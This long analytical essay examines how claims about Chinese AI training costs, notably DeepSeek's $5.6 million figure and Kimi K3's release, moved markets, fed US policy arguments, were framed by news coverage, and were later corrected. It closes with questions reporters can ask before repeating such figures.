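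Zhao's event study supports this reading. It compares American companies that had mentioned generative AI in their calls with investors in 2023 or 2024 with companies that hadn't, leaving out AI developers and their hardware suppliers. Between 21 and 28 January, the first group's shares did about 1.2% better after adjustments for market movements, industry and company characteristics, a difference worth about $200 billion across the group's 733 companies. The AI developers and suppliers lost 4.6% after the same adjustments. The first group's gain was larger among companies that were short of money, which are the ones that should benefit most from a free model, and it did not reverse over the following month.

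Zhao acknowledges that the returns could still reflect hype, and the paper is a preliminary draft. It also presents evidence that companies with larger gains were later more likely to discuss adopting open models and to use DeepSeek's models in their published code. But companies that already talked a lot about AI would probably have done more of both anyway.

The market's reaction to R1 was also unusual. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and finds that shares with high exposure to AI typically outperform others in the days around a release. The cost story that came with R1 is a plausible reason why Nvidia's investors reacted so differently.

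The bond market offers little evidence that investors respond mainly to national competition. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied US government bonds around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open-weight one. Among open models, he found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other models. The sample is small, and many other things happen in the 15 trading days studied on either side of each release. Björkegren lists several possible explanations, including beliefs about who will profit from AI, companies' need to borrow, and release dates that happened to coincide with other market movements.

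### The falls around Kimi K3

Markets fell immediately when K3 came out, but there were other possible causes that week. On 17 July 2026 the main stock indexes in South Korea and Taiwan closed more than 6% lower and Japan's lost 4%, all "on the news" of K3, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). The same day, ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) explained the fall in American chip shares without mentioning K3. It cited investors cashing in after a long rise, higher spending plans at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and fears of higher interest rates.

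Splitting Taboga's two-day figures by day helps to judge between these accounts. The first day's figures come mostly from 金融界's *美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026), a Chinese financial report, and the second day's mostly from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). Each figure in italics is the two-day total minus the other day's figure.

| | 16 July | 17 July | Both days |
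|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −1.0% | −1.5% |
| Chip index (SOX) | −4.3% | *−1.6%* | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | *−2.4%* | −2.2% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.4% | *−2.2%* | −6.5% |

About three quarters of the chip index's fall and two thirds of Alphabet's came on 16 July, when TSMC raised its spending plans and the press reported that Alphabet's next Gemini model would be months late. By the close that day, the chip index had lost more than 22% since mid-June. K3 also came out on 16 July, but several reports date it to the 17th, so many American investors probably heard of it only after trading had ended. If so, the news of K3 coincided with a fall of about 1.6% in American chip shares, much less than the headlines suggested.

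The Asian falls were larger, but Asian investors were also reacting to the previous night's trading in New York, where the American-traded shares of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker, had already lost 13%. Taboga warns against treating even the two-day totals as an upper limit on K3's effect, since other news could have pushed prices up as well as down.

K3 most visibly hurt the shares of rival Chinese developers, although the story was about China catching up with the United States. Zhipu, which had the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3, lost over a third of its value in two days, a percentage fall more than seven times Nvidia's. Bad news about chips can't easily explain that. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open models but have other large businesses, and their shares moved between −1.3% and +3.9%. Taboga concludes that investors saw K3 as one more strong supplier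 at existing prices, whereas they had taken R1 as news about what AI costs to produce.

Investors disagreed about what K3 meant for hardware. In *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), some fund managers expected such a large model to increase demand for memory chips, while another investor said that every free frontier model weakened the case for heavy spending. The same report quoted an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic had lost $314 billion in value. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the futures contracts in Taboga's comparison, which let people bet on the two companies' value before they sell shares to the public. The contracts fell by 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic, so a $314 billion loss would require the companies to have been worth more than $6 trillion together. Neither figure is very reliable, because trading in such contracts can be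 thin.

### The same releases, opposite policies

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out. David Sacks at the White House later cited R1 as proof that the revocation was right, saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer. Dario Amodei cited the same model in support of tighter controls on chip exports. Each had wanted his policy before R1 and used the model as a new argument for it.

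Sacks's argument depended on American rules having slowed American labs, but the Biden order had mainly required developers of very large models to report their plans and safety tests, which is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's success. Amodei's argument depended on a lack of chips constraining DeepSeek, and the company's founder had publicly called the shortage of advanced chips its main problem. The evidence for Amodei's claim was stronger, though this doesn't settle whether export controls are wise overall.

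The same thing happened after K3. Five weeks before its release, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. The day after the release, Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and a push for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he added. Chris McGuire instead used K3 to argue for cutting Chinese companies off from American computing power. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* pointed out that American regulators can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing its weights. This makes American rules less effective, but it also means scrapping them wouldn't have prevented K3.

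American companies had used China as an argument against regulation long before either model. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, set up a website with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The site urged Californians to warn their representatives that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his stated objection was that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not people used them for anything risky. The veto is therefore not evidence that the China argument helped the opponents, though it may have.

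OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. According to Transformer, the submission cited China in every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centers, more use of AI by the government and looser copyright limits on training data. The administration's plan, published in July, also favored building data centers quickly and having the government buy more AI. But Trump's officials had already wanted much of this, so the resemblance is weak evidence that OpenAI persuaded them.

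Samm Sacks of New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The clearest counterexample also comes from 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the race without the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

### Would lighter rules preserve a lead?

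Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether dropping safety rules would help them win. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds three assumptions behind it:

1. A lead gained by moving faster will last.
2. Safety rules slow developers down considerably.
3. The extra speed makes the country safer on balance.

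He rejects all three. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. Estimates of the gap in months are more reliable than such percentages, and they also support his point that leads are short, since they range from four to seven months. Against the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards pushed carmakers to innovate. Against the third, he argues that unregulated AI would first help people who carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation, then people who want biological weapons, and might finally produce systems nobody can control. If every country drops its rules to get ahead, all of them face these dangers and none keeps its advantage.

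The best reply starts from his own first point. If a foreign lab can match a dangerous ability within months and give it away, strict rules at home impose costs on American companies without keeping the ability out of anyone's hands for long. Even a short lead may also matter a lot, either because AI speeds up AI research, as Amodei expects, or because the lead gives a country time to prepare defences. And the evidence from environmental rules may not carry over, because an AI lab isn't much like a car factory.

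The strength of this reply depends on the type of rule. If safety testing delayed every American release by six weeks, about as long as Anthropic's employees used Mythos Preview before its launch, a five-month lead measured by release dates would shrink to three and a half months. It wouldn't keep shrinking with each new model, because developers can continue their research while the tests run. A rule that made research 10% slower would take about 1.2 months off the lead every year and eliminate it in about four years, if Chinese labs kept their present speed.

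The reply is therefore a reason to avoid rules that slow research, but a weak reason to oppose testing models before release. Abiri's argument is strongest on testing, since tests can catch dangers in the most capable models before anyone else has matched them. His claim that good regulation speeds up innovation is less certain and isn't needed for this conclusion.

### Race talk and negotiations

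Transformer also argues that the race narrative undermines cooperation between the United States and China. It cites the criticism of Senator Bernie Sanders, who appeared with two Chinese scientists at a Capitol Hill panel to call for international cooperation on regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

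But the week after the panel, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Shenzhen talks followed in November. So talk of a race does not always prevent cooperation.

A weaker claim, that the two governments would have agreed on more without the race narrative, might still be true, but nobody can observe how the talks would have gone without it. The November talks produced few published details, which fits the idea that distrust limits what leaders can promise. But rivalry also gives governments a reason to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first major nuclear test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and fear of losing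 control of a race may have led Trump and Xi to negotiate too.

### What the news emphasizes

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) is the most relevant large study of news coverage. It compares 8,924 English-language stories about AI, from 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, with 4,000 stories on other subjects. Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to summarize the moral of each story in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. They then grouped many of the keywords into morals of caution, such as risk and regulation, and morals of innovation, such as progress and growth.

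North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than stories from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, and they put less emphasis on progress, cooperation and competitiveness. But North American news was more negative in general. By the models' estimate, 33% of its stories about AI were negative, compared with 41% of its stories on other subjects. Adjusting for how negative each story was reduced the difference in caution to 5.0 points.

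Piper and Pearman conclude that much of the caution reflects North American journalism rather than a special worry about AI. Their adjustment for negativity may go too far, though. A story that warns about AI is usually negative because of the warning, so the adjustment also removes some of the caution the study set out to measure. The true regional difference in attitudes to AI could lie between the two figures or even outside them, since the language models' keyword rankings agreed only moderately at best.

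The low emphasis on competitiveness is a little surprising if one assumes American news constantly describes AI as a national race. But the study's sample ends in September 2024, four months before R1 was released. It also covers only news in English, and Chinese publishers produce much of their English news for foreign readers.

The Bluesky study covers R1, but it counts posts containing "deepseek" and models how they spread between users who follow each other. It can help explain how quickly a subject becomes popular, but not whether people came to believe that DeepSeek had trained a model for $6 million. Zhao found that the tone of business news about companies already interested in AI became more positive after R1, but journalists may have been reacting to those companies' rising share prices.

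### What the public believes

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% were surveys, and about 31 (12.4%) were survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. Most of the studies asked about trust, benefits and worries, often in a particular field such as health care or policing. Hardly any dealt with AGI. Biały and colleagues finished collecting studies in March 2025, too early to include much research on the reaction to DeepSeek.

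Surveys suggest that many Americans don't accept the trade-off that Sacks offers. In a Gallup poll in the spring of 2025, about 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. That answer is easier to give when no rival is mentioned. The result might be different if respondents were told that China was about to take the lead, so experiments are more useful here.

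One early experiment did vary the message about China. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, all of whom read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news item arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, others read one of two items about the danger of war, and a control group read nothing more. The item about staying ahead hardly changed anyone's views, but one of the warnings about war reduced support for spending more on military AI. Many people favoured both military investment and cooperation with China, and saw no conflict between them.

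The control group also read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show the effect of the race narrative itself. It is from well before ChatGPT, and it measured support for military spending and cooperation rather than for safety rules.

None of this research measures whether a story about a cheap model, a $30 copy or a Chinese success changes people's views of how capable AI is. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing half of a sample the headline about replicating DeepSeek for $30, and the other half a version which adds that the copy is a tiny model that plays one number game. Both groups would then say what they think the $30 model can do, how fast AI is progressing, and whether they support safety rules. With about 800 people, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between the groups.

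A randomized experiment would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the event, which share prices, lobbying documents and counts of news stories can't do. But it would measure opinions a few minutes after people had read a single headline. Investors and legislators hear the same claim many times and have advisers who can tell them what is wrong with it.

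## How analysts and reporters check and correct these claims

DeepSeek's researchers published their $5.576 million figure in December 2024 and were the first to disclose what it excluded, in the next sentence. In June 2026, a news site presented the same omission as new and called the figure a lie.

### One correction over eighteen months

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* makes it easy to miss its warning that the cost estimate excludes experiments. Its abstract gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's "full training", and the caption of its cost table mentions the assumed rental price but not the excluded experiments, so anyone who copied only the table left out the warning. When V3 came out, even a careful reader like Willison took the figure to mean that developers could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million.

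In January 2025, before R1's release, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that pricing a model by its final training run alone was deceptive. After a reader objected, he added a note acknowledging that DeepSeek had itself stated the limits of its cost figure, and that his complaint was mostly about the public's reaction.

On 27 January, McKenna quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who had found the warning in the paper and considered a $6 million price for R1 wildly misleading. McKenna's article had repeated that price a few paragraphs earlier. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America had also called the claim misleading by the next day because it excluded research and experiments. SemiAnalysis published its estimates on 31 January. On 10 February, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final round of training (Sun and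 Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*).

Academic papers kept making the comparison even though the correction was easy to find by then. In February, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put V3's cost at a fiftieth of that of comparable models. In August, *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compared V3's cost with about $100 million for GPT-4o, a ratio of roughly one to eighteen. A month later, *LLMs4All* (2025) used $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, which puts V3's cost between a ninth and an eighteenth of GPT-4's. DeepSeek's figure hardly changed from paper to paper, but the American figures varied because OpenAI hasn't published a similar breakdown and each paper relied on a different estimate.

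The cycle of claims and corrections repeated in September 2025, when DeepSeek disclosed a $294,000 training cost for R1. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* presented that sum as the cost of training the model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* correctly explained that the sum excluded the cost of V3, but it put V3's cost between tens of millions and several hundred million dollars, many times the figure DeepSeek had published for V3.

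In November 2025, Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* compared CNBC's figure of $4.6 million for Moonshot's Kimi K2 with the billions OpenAI spends on research and development, and concluded that China was "in a different universe" on development costs. Dario Amodei had warned against this kind of comparison ten months earlier.

The Monexus' *The $6 Million Lie* (2026) cited a 7 June 2026 episode of the technology show TBPN as its source. But its SemiAnalysis figures date from January 2025, and TBPN Digest's *DeepSeek's real cost and the new AI reasoning paradigm, explained* (2025), dated 31 January, covers many of the same points. The Monexus seems to have reported an old broadcast as news. It also repeated the suspicion that DeepSeek was hiding R1's computing costs, nine months after DeepSeek published them.

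### Why the first version lasted

The $6 million figure was short and exact, came from the company itself, and explained how a little-known firm could have matched OpenAI. Critics could say that developing V3 had cost more, but not how much more. Their estimates ranged from tens of millions of dollars to more than two billion.

The first descriptions of a technology can also last. Monash Lens' *DeepSeek’s AI* gives the example of Dolly the cloned sheep, whose announcement in 1997 raised fears of human cloning and soon led many places to ban it. The example is only suggestive, because legislators might have banned human cloning however the press had described Dolly.

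Psychologists have studied a related problem called the continued influence effect. In the usual experiment, participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an invented event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one retracts that claim. Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Researchers compare their answers with those of people who read no correction and people who never read about the liquids.

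According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction typically makes people rely less on the false cause, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read about it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that people continue to rely on the false cause even when they remember the correction.

Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after a correction differ a lot. In 2017 Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Corrections had a large effect, between 1.14 and 1.33 standard deviations, but the misinformation still had an influence of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. At the lower end, an average person who had read the claim and its correction would rely on the claim more than about 77% of people who had never read it. In 2020 Nathan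 Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a much smaller remaining influence, a correlation of 0.05. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would lower the 77% to 54%. The two analyses included different experiments, which may explain much of the difference. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work less well when people have heard the claim repeatedly or when the correction comes late.

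Corrections work better when they supply another explanation, for example that an arsonist started the fire. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* reports that both meta-analyses support this, though the false claim rarely loses all its influence. One theory is that a retraction alone leaves a gap in the story, and that readers prefer a false explanation to none. *Vaccination against misinformation* finds that preparing people for misinformation also reduces its influence.

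These results apply only partly to AI costs. The participants had nothing at stake in an imaginary warehouse, whereas investors can lose money by believing a wrong number. The statement about the liquids was false, but DeepSeek's figure was about right for what it measured, so the company had nothing to retract. Readers drew the wrong conclusion from it. The effect may also depend on the kind of claim. *Did he or didn't he* describes mixed evidence on whether retracted claims about a person keep their influence, possibly because such claims often aren't part of a connected story.

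DeepSeek's cost figure was part of a larger story, and it plausibly lasted because correcting it left a gap in that story. A reporter can easily fill the gap by telling readers that the final run used about $6 million of chip time and that the research behind it probably cost several times that. The lack of such a replacement may also have helped the $1.6 billion estimate for DeepSeek's servers spread, even though that estimate isn't comparable to the original figure.

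### Correctors with something to gain

Nearly everyone who corrected DeepSeek's figure in early 2025 had a stake in the issue. Hassabis and Amodei ran rival labs, Baker managed a hedge fund, and SemiAnalysis sold research on chips. Alexandr Wang, who told CNBC that DeepSeek secretly had about 50,000 H100s, ran the data company Scale AI and had described AI as a war the United States must win. But ignoring them would leave very few people who knew the subject, so it is more useful to separate the claims others can check from the rest.

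Anyone can confirm Hassabis's point about the final round of training by reading DeepSeek's paper. Sun and Mackenzie report that he also told Bloomberg that Google's Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek, adding, "We just don't talk about it very much." He gave no figures, so readers can't rely on that claim.

Simple arithmetic settles some of the other claims. Ted Mortonson of the investment bank Baird doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model with weakened H800 chips. But to train the model in the hours DeepSeek reported, the chips only had to run at about 23% of their top speed. Wang's claim is harder to check, but even if it were true, it wouldn't contradict DeepSeek's figure, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one job.

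Readers should also separate the facts given by someone with a stake in the issue from the recommendation that follows. On 29 January 2025, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important. The same day, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Both accepted that DeepSeek's engineers had been impressively efficient, and a reader can agree without accepting either policy position. In testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen of CSIS saw "some merit" in parts of the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China, but rejected the claim that advanced AI doesn't need huge numbers of American chips.

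Statements that go against the speaker's own interest deserve extra weight. Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, reported that Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, disowned the $4.6 million figure. He had little to gain from this, because the figure made his company look even thriftier than DeepSeek, though his answer doesn't establish what the model cost.

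Amodei gave a good example of self-correction. He had said in interviews that DeepSeek had "50,000 H100's", but SemiAnalysis had estimated 50,000 Hopper chips, a family that also includes the H800 and the weaker H20. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei called this "subtly incorrect", explained that he had assumed the best-known Hopper chip, and gave the right description. He added that the difference didn't change the situation much.

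The mix of chips did matter for smuggling, though. The United States had never allowed H100s to go to China, but it had allowed H800s until October 2023 and still allowed H20s. If DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, it would have had to smuggle all of them, while a mixture of the three required far fewer illegal chips. By correcting the claim, Amodei gave up a dramatic argument for the stricter enforcement he wanted. But he made the correction in the sixth footnote of an essay, which few people who heard the interviews will have read.

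### When a correction goes too far

DeepSeek's number was incomplete, but some people who corrected it also suggested that the company had lied. Slashdot ran a headline that DeepSeek had spent over $500 million on Nvidia chips "Despite Low-Cost AI Claims" (*DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips*). The two figures don't conflict, because the low cost was for one training run and the chips were also used for many other jobs. Wccftech's "400 times higher" claim rested on the same confusion. The Monexus called the $6 million "almost entirely fiction", although DeepSeek had published the GPU hours, the rental price it assumed and the costs it excluded, and outsiders' calculations support the hours.

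Details also changed as people retold them. Patel and colleagues put the cost of operating DeepSeek's chips at $944 million. TBPN Digest described this sum as "mostly R&D and salaries", and The Monexus called it an annual cost, mainly for research salaries and computing for experiments. Salaries can't be the main part. SemiAnalysis counted about 150 employees, and if each earned $1.3 million, the sum DeepSeek reportedly offered promising candidates, salaries would total $195 million, about a fifth of the $944 million.

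Other critics almost denied that DeepSeek had made any progress. Hassabis saw no "new silver bullet technologies", and Mortonson thought American engineers must already have looked at the same ideas. The basic ideas may have been familiar, but DeepSeek still trained V3 with an eleventh of the GPU-hours Meta had used for Llama 3.1. SemiAnalysis, whose figures critics often quote, credited DeepSeek with innovations that leading labs had not yet achieved and expected Western labs to copy them almost immediately.

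Automated fact-checkers can make similar mistakes. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes a language model that checked the statement that DeepSeek had trained V3 for about $5.6 million using "2,788M" GPU-hours. The model correctly rejected the statement, which contained an error a human annotator had missed. At 2,788 million GPU-hours, training would have cost about $5.6 billion. But the model also falsely claimed that the $5.6 million was an outside estimate that did not appear in DeepSeek's paper. *DeepResearchEval* lists the case among the model's correct judgments, but a reporter who copied the explanation would have repeated the false claim.

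### Six questions

Most of the errors in these stories would come to light if a reporter asked six questions before repeating a claim:

1. What did someone actually measure?
2. What does the figure leave out?
3. What is the comparison, and do both sides of it date from the same time?
4. Who tested the claim, and could someone else repeat the test?
5. What would the existing trend have led one to expect?
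6. What would follow if the claim were true?

The first three usually take only a few minutes with the original document. The fifth takes some background knowledge, such as Amodei's guess that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. Even a rough rate helps, because without one every fall in cost looks like a breakthrough.

### "Roughly one-tenth as much to train"

In one example from July 2026, *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) cited UBS, the Swiss bank, for the claim that training one of China's best models may take "roughly one-tenth as much" money as training a comparable foreign one. *Chinese AI's Cost Advantage Keeps Growing, UBS Securities Says* (Zhang, 2026) attributed the estimate more specifically to Xiong Wei, an internet analyst at UBS Securities, who was speaking to reporters after Kimi K3's release.

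**What was measured?** Neither article gives an amount in dollars or GPU-hours, and Xiong has used similar fractions for other costs. In December 2025, Xiong put Chinese internet companies' capital expenditure at a tenth of their American peers', according to Yicai's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. In September 2026, Xiong thought research and development might cost some Chinese developers less than 10% of what it cost their international peers (Zhang, in *Chinese AI Models Are Winning on Efficiency, Not Subsidies, UBS Securities Says*). All three statements could be true, but they describe different costs, so a reporter should ask which one the UBS data support.

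The articles don't explain whether the training cost includes experiments, staff, data or failed runs. Including them makes a large difference, since final training runs accounted for only about 10% to 23% of research computing at the three companies Denain and Wu studied.

Checking a cost claim requires knowing which models are being compared and when they were trained. Zhang reported a comparison with "top overseas peers", while Li wrote "comparable" systems. These are different baselines, because the best American models were better than the best Chinese ones in July 2026. Neither article names the models on either side or gives their training dates. Xiong also attributed part of the cost gap to Chinese models' generally smaller size, so some of the saving comes from building a smaller product.

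Apparently only UBS tested this claim. Both articles report the same analyst's estimate, so they count as one source. UBS serves investors, who may own or want to buy shares in these companies. The American half of the comparison must be largely guesswork, because the leading American labs don't publish their training costs. In September, Xiong acknowledged that UBS also had to estimate how much of an American model is active at once.

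The accounts of publicly traded Chinese developers offer a partial check. Denain and Wu's percentages imply that in one year Z.ai spent about $27 million on final training runs and MiniMax about $32 million, or about an eighteenth and a fifteenth of the roughly $480 million OpenAI spent. A tenth is therefore not absurdly low. But these are totals for whole companies, and OpenAI was training larger and stronger models.

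**What was the expected trend?** If costs fall fourfold per year, a company five months behind the leader should be able to match the leader's older model for a little over half its cost. Matching it for a tenth of the cost should take about 20 months. If K3 really cost a tenth as much as the American models it matched, Moonshot beat the trend more than fivefold, perhaps with some help from distillation. That would be much bigger news than either article suggested. The tenth more likely refers to weaker models, to larger American ones, or to a different kind of cost.

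Even if the claim were true, customers would not necessarily pay a tenth as much. Xiong put Chinese prices at 10% to 20% of foreign ones on average, but K3's at about 30%. Fortune listed prices per million output tokens of $15 for K3, $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. The prices of these three Chinese models differ by a factor of about 17, so they are weak evidence of what the models cost to train.

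Cheap training also wouldn't guarantee profits. Xiong called Chinese developers' gross margins of 20% to 40% healthy, while the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies described the industry's profitability as weak (BOFIT (2026)). Both can be right, because gross margin excludes research spending. If training is that cheap, more companies should be able to afford it, but they would still need chips to serve customers. Xiong considered the shortage of these chips the main limit on Chinese developers' revenue.

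A reporter could print this:

An analyst at UBS Securities estimates that leading Chinese AI models cost about a tenth as much to train as top foreign ones. The reported estimate leaves out which models were compared and whether the figure includes research costs, and the leading American developers do not publish their costs.

If there is room, a second sentence should give firmer figures. For example, in one year Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research and development, and OpenAI spent about $5 billion.

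### What developers and evaluators could publish

Developers could prevent many of these errors by publishing one table that lists the GPU-hours for each stage of training, the type of chip, the number of training tokens and a rough range for the experiments. The caption would state what the table excludes, so that people who copy the table couldn't easily leave that out. The only drawback is that the reported figure would look less impressive, which companies may not want. Interconnects pointed out that labs use their computing power to attract staff, and that a Chinese lab short of chips has good reason to advertise how much it can do with few of them.

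Companies would have more to lose by filling in the rest of the table. Chinese companies would reveal to American officials which chips they have. When DeepSeek published R1's costs, it also had to disclose that it had used A100 chips for early work on a smaller model, when officials already suspected it of having banned H100s. American companies would reveal their spending to competitors and their markups to customers. An outside auditor could confirm a total without publishing the details, but developers would have to pay for the audit and give the auditor access to their records.

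Evaluators could follow CAISI and choose their benchmarks before seeing the results. With each score, they could also publish the release date of the older model it matches, the margin of error and the score that the trend would have predicted. The prediction would make many results look ordinary, so evaluators would probably get less press coverage. Publishing retired test questions would let outsiders judge whether the tests were fair, but evaluators would have to keep writing new ones. Banks and research firms could name the models behind their ratios, though some make their money by selling that detail to clients.
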